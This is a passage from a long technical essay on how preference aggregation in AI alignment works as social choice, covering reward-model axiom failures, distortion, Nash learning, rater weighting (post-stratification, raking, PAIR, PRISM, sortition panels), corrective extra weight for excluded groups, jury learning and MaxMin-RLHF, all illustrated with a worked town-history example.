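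The proof uses responses with two features, say detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Most people value both, so they rank a first and c last. The rest dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they have the opposite ranking. The best fit spaces a, b and c equally on the reward scale, which the model can achieve by rewarding detail and ignoring warmth.

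If we now add a near-copy of each response, and the copy of c is slightly less detailed and slightly warmer than c, the majority prefers the copy for its warmth and the minority prefers it for having less detail. But the reward model's scores still depend almost entirely on detail, so it ranks the copy below c. There are too few comparisons between c and its copy, and the two responses differ too little, for those comparisons to change the fit.

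Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the gaps between scores. When people disagree, the loss penalizes large gaps, because every gap counts as an error for somebody. Training uses the available gaps on the comparisons where they reduce the loss most, and may leave none for a unanimous but minor preference. The paper shows that four responses are enough for the failure to occur. With three, as in the town-history example, it can occur only if the responses' features lie on a straight line.

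A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy find the same failure with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with small neural networks whose parameters have a fixed maximum size. They restore the guarantee for linear models under idealised conditions, where comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all differences are equally large. That suggests choosing the comparison data more carefully.

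*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proposes a different rule, which considers only rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Within those limits, it fills the places from the top down with the responses that win the most majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers another algorithm, which produced fewer axiom violations than linear Bradley–Terry training in tests on artificial and real preferences.

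Raters in a large and varied pool rarely all agree, so the failure may seldom occur in its pure form. Hollender and Kraiczy think it is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could then be better than another on every principle and still get the lower reward.

### Comparisons hide how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use an imagined chatbot that advises school students on applying to college to show what can go wrong when comparisons leave out the strength of preferences. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but students who can't afford college without the grant lose a great deal.

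*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage as the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. In the example's population, a policy that always gives P has a ratio of 0.82/0.60, or about 1.37.

Their model assumes that people sometimes choose the response they like less, and do so more often when the two are close. A person with utilities u(y) and u(z), both between 0 and 1, prefers y with probability

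1 / (1 + e^(−k(u(y) − u(z)))),

where k measures how reliably choices follow utilities. Some information about intensity survives in these errors, but not enough. Take k = 5, and suppose that a fifth of the population values response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four fifths value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses a over any rival 99% of the time, while the nearly indifferent majority chooses the rival only 62% of the time. Overall, a wins about half its contests, and so does every other response. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others only 0.08.

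If each rater supplies only one comparison, no aggregation rule can reliably identify the response that raters value most on average. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the trained policy. They prove that every rule has a distortion of at least about k/2 when k is large, where a higher k means that raters more consistently choose the response they prefer. Standard reward training (RLHF) has a distortion of at least about k. If the policy must also stay close to its starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. This can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever give, because training then fits those comparisons well but ranks the usable responses in the wrong order. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, so it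 has the same distortion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number, and a wide range suggests that raters were applying different standards. They trained it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which, and the model detected the conflict. A developer would still have to decide how to handle it.

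### Cycles and Nash learning

When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of rewards can reproduce them, because the response with the highest reward would have to beat all the others, and every response in a cycle loses to another. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no cycles, some set of rewards agrees with every majority.

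They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if there are at least three raters and each rater's ranking is partly random. A cycle does little harm if it involves only poor responses near the bottom of the ranking. The result also depends on the assumption that rankings are partly random. In the town-history example, the members of each group share one ranking, and no cycle occurs however many raters take part.

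*Nash learning from human feedback*, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), avoids putting responses on a single scale. It trains a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. The method then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

best policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π beats π′).

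Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy wins at least half the time against any rival policy. In a symmetrical cycle of three responses, where each beats the next by two to one, the best policy gives each response a third of the time. The main algorithm trains the policy against a mixture of its current and original versions, and has been tested on a text-summarising task.

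Nash learning also limits the loss of utility. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion equals the minimum that any rule can guarantee when each rater supplies one comparison, even if the policy has to stay close to the starting model. This is because people must prefer the policy's responses at least half the time when they are compared with those of the policy with the highest average utility. They would prefer them less often if the policy's own average utility were far lower.

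But this guarantee concerns the average over the whole population. Liu and colleagues prove that, when the penalty for drift is negligible, Nash learning mixes responses only if no response beats all the others by a majority. If one does, the policy always gives that response. In the example, P beats all the others in both the pool and the population, so E always gets its worst outcome. In Kim and colleagues' film test, Nash learning had a win rate of 77.1% and, like standard reward training, an α of zero.

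*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, and each gets its own guarantee against the best single policy for its members. In a test that simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, the method reduced distortion in the worst-off group from 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning to 1.08. In the town-history example, this approach could give P to members of M and C to members of E. The system has to know each user's groups during training and use, and the method doesn't help when everyone has to receive the same text.

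### Loss functions built on other voting rules

If the loss function determines the voting rule, developers can choose a rule and design a loss to match. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review a growing body of work that treats voting rules as trainable, and warn that properties built in as soft constraints can fail silently.

An and colleagues designed two such losses. One approximates the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. This loss levels off once a response has a clear lead, so a bigger margin changes it little. The other approximates the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Each comparison adds almost 1 to this loss if the model clearly ranks the two responses in the opposite order, and almost 0 if it clearly ranks them in the same order.

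In simulations with five to nine options, the Kemeny version came much closer to its target ranking than Bradley–Terry training did. The Copeland version found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable but was unreliable near ties. The experiments gave each option its own score and involved no language model, so they don't show how these losses would behave in a full training run.

Neither loss would help E. In the example's pool, the ranking P, C, R contradicts 40 comparisons per 100 raters, fewer than any other ranking, and P wins the most majority contests. If the pool matched the population, both rules would still choose P, but the Borda rule would choose C.

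## Weighting raters to match the population

If the pool in the town-history example had matched the population, the Borda rule would have chosen C. A developer may be able to get this result without recruiting anyone new, by counting some raters' answers more than others'. Pollsters usually do this because the people who answer a survey rarely resemble the electorate.

### Weights from population shares

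The simplest method is post-stratification, which sorts people into groups after the data are in and gives every member of a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the rater pool.

The weight is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 for M and 0.40/0.20 = 2 for E. For every 100 raters, the 80 in M now have 60 votes in total and the 20 in E have 40. In reward training, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss term by the rater's weight divided by the number of comparisons that rater made.

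With these weights, P gets 60 votes against C and 60 against R, for a Borda score of 120. C gets 40 against P and 100 against R, for a score of 140, and R scores 40. C therefore comes first, and the best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for C, 1.24 for P and 0 for R. If the starting model gives all three responses equally often and β = 5, the trained model gives C 82% of the time and P 18%. Before weighting, it gave P 97% of the time. The weights also make refusals more common, because E prefers the refusal to P. With β = 1, refusals rise from 5% of responses to 11%.

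P still wins a pairwise majority vote, 60 to 40. Whether the same weights change the winner depends on the aggregation rule applied after them.

| Rule | Result in the unweighted pool | Result with population weights |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, P against C | P wins 80 to 20 | P wins 60 to 40 |
| Borda rule | P 160, C 120, R 20 | P 120, C 140, R 40 |
| Highest average utility | P 0.80, C 0.76, R 0.10 | P 0.60, C 0.82, R 0.20 |
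| Policy proportional to first choices | P 80%, C 20% | P 60%, C 40% |

Weighting raters can change only the share of the vote that each response gets in each pair. Any change in that share affects the result under the Borda rule's scoring, but it affects a majority vote only if the share crosses one half.

The utility row requires information that pooled comparisons don't contain. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study what a developer could do after estimating each person's preferences separately. They assume that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of a response. Under that assumption, the policy with the highest weighted total utility follows the weighted average of people's preferences, whatever weight the developer gives each person.

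### The price in precision

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on a few people, so their individual quirks matter more. The statistician Leslie Kish proposed a standard measure of this loss, the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted raters that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

In the example, the effective sample size is 100² / (80 × 0.75² + 20 × 2²) = 10,000/125 = 80. The developer pays 100 raters but gets the precision of 80. The loss is much larger when a group is nearly absent from the pool. The next table keeps E at 40% of the population and varies the number of raters from E.

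| Members of E per 100 raters | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 2 | 80 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |

Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in their guide to *balance*, Meta's software for weighting surveys, point out that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to people's answers. The formula is only a rule of thumb when groups differ in their preferences, as M and E do. Weighting also adds no information about E itself. If E were evenly divided on a question, an estimate from 20 members would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, whether each counted once or twice.

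Statisticians often limit the damage by trimming, which means capping the largest weights and then rescaling them all. If the developer caps E's weight at 1.5, the effective sample size rises from 80 to 90. But each member of E then counts exactly twice as much as a member of M, which gives E a third of the total weight and leaves P and C with equal Borda scores. With any lower cap, P wins again, so the choice of cap determines which group gets its way.

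Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020), in *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem. The developer specifies how closely the weighted pool must match each target and how far any weight may depart from the average, for instance by no more than a factor of two, and an algorithm finds the best compromise. Their method can also select a representative subset and weight everyone in it equally. In the example, it would keep all 20 members of E and only 30 of the 80 members of M. The resulting pool of 50 matches the population but is less precise than the weighted pool, which has an effective size of 80. Barratt and colleagues suggest choosing a subset when further work with each person is expensive.

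### Several traits at once

A developer will usually want to match several traits, such as age, sex, ethnicity and education. Post-stratification then needs a separate cell for every combination. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) gives the example of two sexes, two ethnic categories and four age bands, which make 16 cells. Adding three levels of telephone access makes 48. In a pool of 100 raters, many of these cells would contain one person or nobody, and weighting cannot correct for an empty cell.

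The population figures can also be too sparse to provide targets for narrowly defined groups. For a survey of New York City, Gelman's team took its targets from a government survey that reached about 2,000 residents a year. This was enough to estimate the share of white women in the city, but not the share who were also married, aged 30 to 45 and without a high-school diploma.

Raking needs only the total for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the first trait, then the second, and repeats until both totals are right. Suppose that half the population in the town-history example is over 50, but nobody knows how age and group overlap. Matching the groups gives the usual weights of 0.75 and 2, but gives people over 50 only 32.5% of the total weight. Correcting for age raises their share to 50% but lowers E's to 37.6%, and a few more rounds correct both.

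| Raters | Number in the pool | Share of total weight after raking | Weight of each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger M | 50 | 26.5% | 0.53 |
| Older M | 30 | 33.5% | 1.12 |
| Younger E | 15 | 23.5% | 1.57 |
| Older E | 5 | 16.5% | 3.30 |

The effective sample size is now 70. Barratt and colleagues explain that raking finds the most evenly spread weights that match both totals. But its only information about the overlap comes from the pool. Older members of E could make up 5% of the population or 35% with the same totals. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup if better population data exist.

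This is a serious limitation for people who belong to two groups at once. Older members of E may remember things about the town that neither younger members of E nor older members of M do. Everything the model learns about their view comes from five raters, each counted as more than three people. If one of them misreads a question, that mistake is also counted more than three times.

Gelman, who calls survey weighting "a mess", suggests instead using a statistical model to estimate each small cell's answers partly from its own members and partly from similar cells, then combining the estimates in proportion to each cell's share of the population. Applying this method to raters would make the results for older members of E less erratic. It would also pull those results towards the views of other groups, which is a drawback if the aim is to learn how older members of E differ.

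### A simulated test on offensive language

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether population weights improve a trained model. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies labels instead of changing the loss. It calculates post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and includes each label that many times in the training data.

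The researchers started with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real judgements of whether it was offensive. They then invented a population in which half the raters were type A, who are less likely to call a tweet offensive, and half were type B, who are more likely to. If 40% of the real raters had found a tweet offensive and the bias was set at 20 points, a type A rater would have a 20% chance of calling it offensive and a type B rater a 60% chance. The bias ranged from 5 to 30 points.

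The balanced training set had six type A labels and six type B labels per tweet. One skewed set had six type A and three type B, and another had nine type A and three type B. For the six-and-three set, PAIR's weights were 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B, which rescale to 1 and 2, so the method added one copy of each type B label. Kish's formula gives the nine weighted labels an effective sample size of eight.

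The researchers trained classifiers on each set and compared the predicted probabilities with the share of real raters who had called each tweet offensive. The average gap grew as the bias in the skewed sets increased, but with the PAIR set it stayed close to the gap for the balanced set. The F1 score, which measures how well a classifier gives yes-or-no answers, hardly differed between the four sets.

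These two results are consistent. Suppose 30% of the real raters found a tweet offensive and the bias is 20 points, so type A raters call it offensive 10% of the time and type B raters 50%. Offensive labels would make up 30% of the balanced set and 20% of the nine-and-three set. A classifier trained on the skewed set would be ten points too low but would still classify the tweet as not offensive, just as P still wins the majority vote after weighting. A developer who checks only yes-or-no accuracy could therefore miss both the error caused by the skew and the correction made by weighting.

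The results for hate speech were unclear. Over much of the range of biases, the models trained on the skewed and PAIR sets were better calibrated than the one trained on balanced data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of positive labels, which made up only 16.7% of the total, and to the design of the simulation, in which many type A probabilities had already reached zero. When they used only the 360 tweets on which the real raters were closely divided, the balanced and PAIR sets appeared to give better results than the skewed ones.

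The researchers built the simulated raters so that group membership caused their disagreement, and the simulation shows that weighting works in that case. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that weights reduce bias only if the traits used to set them are correlated with people's judgements. Whether real traits are correlated with judgements has to be tested separately, using data from real people.

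### The PRISM dataset

Testing population weights on real preferences requires data about who the raters are, which few preference datasets include. The main exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and values, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often on controversial subjects. They rated the competing responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

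The researchers recruited samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to match the census on age, sex and ethnicity, though some imbalance remained. Participants in the full dataset are still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test how much the choice of raters matters. They had panels drawn from the US sample each choose their highest-rated language model, then measured how the rest of the sample had rated that model. The models chosen by panels of 100 white participants tended to suit the sample as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. The panels chose between finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how training on each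 panel's preferences would have turned out.

### Panels drawn by lot

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on PRISM. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas. They set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Many panels can meet these quotas, so their algorithm designs the lottery to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on, so that people with rare combinations of traits are not excluded.

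One version, Hard Panel, draws a single panel of 145 people and trains only on their comparisons. The other, Soft Panel, keeps everyone and weights each rater by their chance of being drawn. The researchers used both to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with DPO, and compared the results with training on the full pool and on PRISM's US sample.

They judged the results using 75 principles from a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the five models' answers, five times per question. In the table, a model scores 4 for coming first and 0 for coming last.

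| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

In head-to-head comparisons, Hard Panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and Soft Panel beat it 52.0% of the time. The ranking was the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Soft Panel's lead over the full pool was greater in the larger model. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative feedback brings a model closer to the public's values.

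Their own mathematics makes it hard to credit representativeness with most of Hard Panel's lead. Let πᵢ be the chance that the lottery selects rater i, and let Lᵢ be the average loss on that rater's comparisons. Averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw,

expected Hard Panel loss = (1/145) × Σ πᵢLᵢ = Soft Panel loss.

Both versions have the same demographic target on average, but Hard Panel won almost 12 percentage points more often than chance, while Soft Panel won only 2 points more often. This suggests that meeting the target on average does not account for most of the improvement.

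Something else must account for the difference. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have done well by chance. Their confidence intervals reflect variation between questions and rankings, but not between panels or training runs. The smaller dataset may itself have helped. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each Hard Panel comparison came up about 20 times and each full-pool comparison only twice. Both models trained on small datasets beat both models trained on the large one. The starting model had no previous instruction training, so repeated training on a few conversations might have made it better at conversation whoever the raters were.

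Sana and colleagues partly checked this by retraining Hard Panel for fewer steps, until its parameters had moved about as far from the starting point as the full pool's had. It still came first, but it had seen each comparison about 12 times. They did not test a panel of 145 people drawn at random from the whole pool, without quotas, which would have been a better control.

Even Soft Panel's small gain may come at least partly from reducing the influence of the busiest raters rather than from demographics. Its loss gives each rater the same influence before applying the weights, however many comparisons the rater made, whereas training on the full pool counts every comparison equally.

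The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 members were in PRISM's US group, and 27 were in the UK group. A British Protestant could fill a place meant to represent American Protestants. The evaluation raises a further doubt because the same AI model wrote the questions and ranked the answers. Its repeated rankings mostly agreed with one another, but nobody checked whether people agreed with them.

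### Raters who differ from the people they represent

Post-stratification assumes that the raters in each cell are like a random sample of the people in that cell. Sarig and colleagues show how this can fail with the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, which had about 2.4 million replies and wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the US presidential election. Its mailing lists under-represented poorer voters, but later research suggests a bigger problem was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply. Demographic weights can't correct for that if the people who replied differ from others of the same age, sex and income.

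The same can happen with raters. Suppose a tenth of E's members in the population share M's ranking, but half of E's members in the pool do, perhaps because crowdwork attracts people who have more in common with M. If the pool represented E's views accurately, C would beat P by 136 to 128. With weights of 0.75 and 2, the actual pool gives P 160, C 120 and R 20. These are the same scores as in the original unweighted pool, even though the demographics now match the population.

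Demographic traits are also weak predictors of what people think. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict the judgements of 2,614 raters on five tasks, including offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions if the model had already been trained on that person's judgements, but made almost no difference for new raters. This was because the model had mostly been using rare combinations of traits to identify individuals.

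Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Demographic details added little to predictions of people's ratings, except in a survey of political opinion, where party affiliation was informative. Short descriptions of raters' values, which a language model had inferred from their earlier answers, usually predicted the ratings better. *ExpertIVS* (2026) also found that demographic details added little, though its respondents were simulated. It gave language models descriptions of people's values and had them answer a values survey. Removing the demographic details lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%.

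Other work finds that raters' traits matter in some combinations and for some texts. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed four datasets on harmful language. In two, no trait had a clear effect by itself once the analysis allowed for differences between individual raters, but in one of those two, hateful words affected older raters' judgements more than younger raters'. The patterns varied between datasets, so weights that suit one task may not suit another. Orlikowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that identity matters most when the text is about the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments.

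Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *DVMap*, make the best case for demographics. They found that religion, income or occupation predicted some values in the World Values Survey much better than country did. They then trained a model to predict answers from 11 traits. The model chose the right answer for 48.6% of questions about new combinations of traits, slightly more than much larger models did. The test was favourable because the researchers had removed cases in which people with identical traits gave different answers.

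Poor predictions about individuals don't make weights useless, because weights only have to correct an average. For any pair of responses, the correction is

change in the vote = change in the group's share × difference between the groups' votes.

In the town-history example, weighting raises E's share by 20 percentage points, and the groups disagree completely about P and C, so the vote also moves by 20 points. If the groups differed by 10 points, the same weights would move the vote by only 2 points. The effective sample size would be 80 in both cases. Weighting is therefore worthwhile when groups differ sharply, but otherwise it reduces precision for little benefit.

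A developer could weight by values instead. Censuses don't record values, but the developer could ask raters some questions from a large values survey and weight the raters so that their answers match the survey's results. Eckman and colleagues recommend starting with social-science research on which characteristics affect both people's judgements and their willingness to work as raters.

### What a matched pool still lacks

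Weighting raters to match the population only corrects for a group's absence from the rater pool. It doesn't add responses that the model never drafted, and if a group has learned to expect little, extra weight gives those low expectations more influence.

A group can also be too small to benefit from matched weights. If E made up less than a third of the population, P would win under the Borda rule even if the weights matched the population perfectly. The founders in the example drove E's ancestors off the land, so E's present share of the population may be a result of that exclusion. Weighting raters to match the census would carry the effect of the exclusion into the model. To avoid this, E would need more weight than its population share.

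## Giving excluded groups more than their population share

People defend corrective weighting for at least four reasons: to repair past wrongs, to protect a minority that always loses, to use what the group knows, and to reflect how much it has at stake. These reasons support different weights, on different questions and for different lengths of time. We can compare them by supposing that population weights have already raised E to 40% of the total, then asking how much more each member of E should count than a member of M.

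### Repair

In *The Votes of Black Americans Should Count Twice*, an article for The Nation, the law professor Brandon Hasbrouck (2020) proposes counting every Black resident's ballot twice in US elections. The proposal also covers Native Americans and others who have suffered similar disenfranchisement.

The argument is partly about present inequality. Wyoming has about 580,000 residents, 93% of them white, and gets three votes in the Electoral College, which formally chooses the president. A mostly Black district in Georgia with 710,000 residents has no electors of its own. Equal counting would correct that, just as population weights correct a skewed rater pool. But the argument is also about poll taxes, literacy tests and other past barriers to voting, which equal counting from now on wouldn't make up for.

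Hasbrouck prefers doubling because it is clear, and doesn't calculate the factor from the size of the harm. Theodore Johnson had earlier proposed counting each Black vote as five thirds of a vote, echoing the constitutional clause that counted three fifths of the enslaved population. Hasbrouck rejects that number because it ties the remedy to one clause. In the town-history example, doubling would give E 57% of the total weight, and Johnson's factor 53%. Hasbrouck gives no end date for double counting.

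If someone measured the shortfall in a group's past influence, it could be used to set both the size of the extra weight given as repair and the date it ends. Suppose E had 20% of the influence over three earlier rounds of training, half its population share. Giving it 60% for the next three rounds would raise its average across all six to 40%, and the extra weight could then stop. During those three rounds, a member of E would count 2.25 times as much as a member of M. This would make up for E's exclusion from rater pools, but not for the loss of its land.

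In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) apply the idea of repair to machine learning. One of their examples is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rank job applicants. The tool did not use gender directly, but it learned from ten years of records from a mostly male workforce and marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. They suggest that such a tool should instead raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and take account of how gender combines with race, age and disability, and that the company shouldn't use machine learning for hiring if this isn't feasible.

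That remedy helps the people a system makes decisions about, whereas rater weights give a group's raters more influence over training. The extra influence therefore provides redress only if it leads to answers that leave the group better off. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) argues for redress at greater length. *Redress and worldmaking* (Zhang, 2023) notes that philosophers disagree about how to define reparations.

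### Protection, knowledge and stakes

People who lose one vote can usually hope to win another, but a minority may never win if the same division recurs on every question. The philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), argued that oppressed groups should receive public support to organise, a right to put forward proposals that decision-makers must consider, and a veto over policies that affect them directly. On this view, E might have a veto over how the model tells the town's history but only its ordinary weight on recipes. The protection would last as long as the group remained oppressed.

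The legal scholar Lani Guinier, in *The Tyranny of the Majority* (1994), favoured cumulative voting, a remedy that leaves everyone with the same number of votes. In an election for five seats, each voter has five votes and may give them all to one candidate. If 20 voters out of 100 do this for the same candidate, that candidate gets 100 votes and is sure of a seat, because the other 80 voters' 400 votes aren't enough to put five candidates ahead.

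A developer could adapt this by giving each rater ten votes to spread over ten disputed prompts. If the 80 members of M in the original pool put one vote on each prompt, and the 20 members of E put five votes on each of two prompts, E wins each of those two by 100 votes to 80. If M knew which two prompts E had chosen, it could outvote E on them, but only by putting fewer votes on the others.

One reason to give a group extra weight is that its members may be better judges of a harm they experience. Munir and colleagues cite research in which men's perceptions of street safety did not reflect the risks women experienced. If raters make independent errors, the most accurate rule weights each vote by the logarithm of that rater's odds of being right, a standard extension of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that members of E are right 80% of the time about whether a passage demeans their ancestors,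 and members of M are right 60% of the time. Each vote from E then gets about 3.4 times the weight of a vote from M (log(0.8/0.2) / log(0.6/0.4)). If both groups are equally accurate, as they may be about the town's founding date, their votes get equal weight. The same applies if members of M learn to recognise the harm as well as members of E do.

Finally, some philosophers think people should have influence over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defended this principle in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). In the example, the choice between P and C is worth 1 to a member of E and 0.3 to a member of M, so each member of E should count about 3.3 times as much. But the choice between P and a refusal is worth 0.5 to a member of E and 1 to a member of M, so there each member of E should count half as much. This principle can therefore reduce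 an excluded group's weight. It also depends on comparing utilities between people.

| Reason | Weight of a member of E, if a member of M counts once | Questions it applies to | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 in Hasbrouck's proposal | All | When the repair is complete; Hasbrouck gives no date |
| Protection of a permanent minority | A veto for Young; 1 for Guinier | Those that affect E directly for Young; any for Guinier | When E no longer needs protection |
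| Knowledge | 3.4 with the accuracies above | Those on which E judges better | When other raters judge as well |
| Stakes | 3.3 for P against C; 0.5 for P against R | Each one separately | When the stakes change |

The arguments from knowledge and stakes require weights that vary between prompts, so a developer who applies one multiplier to all of a group's comparisons is relying on something like Hasbrouck's argument.

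### When extra weight changes the result

Under majority voting, extra weight changes the result only if it gives E more than half of the total. In the original pool, 20 members of E face 80 members of M, so each member of E must count more than four times as much as a member of M for C to beat P. At exactly four times, the vote is tied, and the effective sample size is

(80 × 1 + 20 × 4)² / (80 × 1² + 20 × 4²) = 25,600/400 = 64.

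Population weights already give a ratio of about 2.7. If the developer raises it to 3.9, the result becomes less precise, but P still wins.

At a weight just above four, E wins every disputed pair, including the one between P and the refusal, where E prefers the refusal. The majority ranking becomes C, R, P, so the reward model learns to score a refusal above the response that 60% of the population like best. A developer who wanted only to make the model mention the founders' conduct would also have raised the score of refusals.

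The Borda rule responds more gradually. C wins once E has more than a third of the total weight, and the refusal doesn't overtake P until E has more than two thirds. The next table shows the weight each member of E needs, as a multiple of the weight of a member of M, if the pool matches the population.

| E's share of the population | For C to win a majority vote | For C to win under the Borda rule |
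|---|---|---|
| 40% | More than 1.5 | No extra weight |
| 30% | More than 2.3 | More than 1.2 |
| 20% | More than 4 | More than 2 |
| 10% | More than 9 | More than 4.5 |

Doubling the votes of a group that makes up 10% of the population raises its share of the vote to only 18%, which would change neither result. A small group may therefore need a very large multiplier or a different rule.

These thresholds depend on each group being unanimous. In the original pool, if 20 of M's 80 raters preferred C, each member of E would need to count only twice as much as a member of M, instead of four times. If M were unanimous but 5 of E's 20 raters preferred P, each member of E would need to count eight times as much.

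### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the people who use a classifier choose whose judgements it follows. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. A practitioner then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight other people. The system randomly selects matching raters to fill the seats, predicts their answers and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and reports the median result.

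The weights apply when the classifier is used, so changing them doesn't require retraining. They can also vary by subject, which fits the argument from knowledge better than a fixed multiplier does. For example, a forum could give women more seats when a comment concerns women's rights.

Five people had rated each of the dataset's 107,620 social media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier predicted individual raters' answers to new comments with an average error of 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for jury learning. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black raters, with an error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65. Most of the overall improvement came from using each rater's earlier answers, since a version that used only the content and the raters' groups had an error of 0.81.

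Orlikowski and colleagues later found that demographic traits barely improve predictions for raters who weren't in the model's training data, which supports the same conclusion. A practitioner can fill a seat with a Black woman whose judgements the system has learned from the dataset, but can't assume her predicted answers represent those of other Black women.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose twelve-person juries for an imaginary platform, and analysed 16 of the results. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as a random draw from the dataset would have produced, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Using these juries changed an average of 13.6% of the classifier's decisions on whether a comment was toxic. Pairs of raters had disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% for the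 others.

The moderators' reasons resemble the separate arguments for extra weight. Seven mentioned a group's experience or knowledge of the issue, six mentioned marginalisation or historical harm, and four mentioned groups that the sample comments had targeted. But they acted on all these reasons by allocating the same twelve seats, so no one can tell from the jury's makeup which reason justified the extra seats or when they should end.

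The 13.6% figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that moderation improved. Gordon and colleagues didn't test whether members of the affected groups preferred the new decisions. Later work has applied related ideas to language models. Sana and colleagues, for example, trained a model on a selected panel's comparisons, but their quotas aimed to match groups' shares of the population, not exceed them.

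### Helping whichever group is worst off

Several training methods give extra weight to a group because the model serves it badly, whatever its history. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the usual goal of maximising average reward with

best policy = the π that maximises the lowest average reward of any group,

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

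The method doesn't require raters' demographics. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their comparisons, and retrains each model on its assigned raters. These steps repeat until the assignments settle. Policy training then repeatedly identifies the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward.

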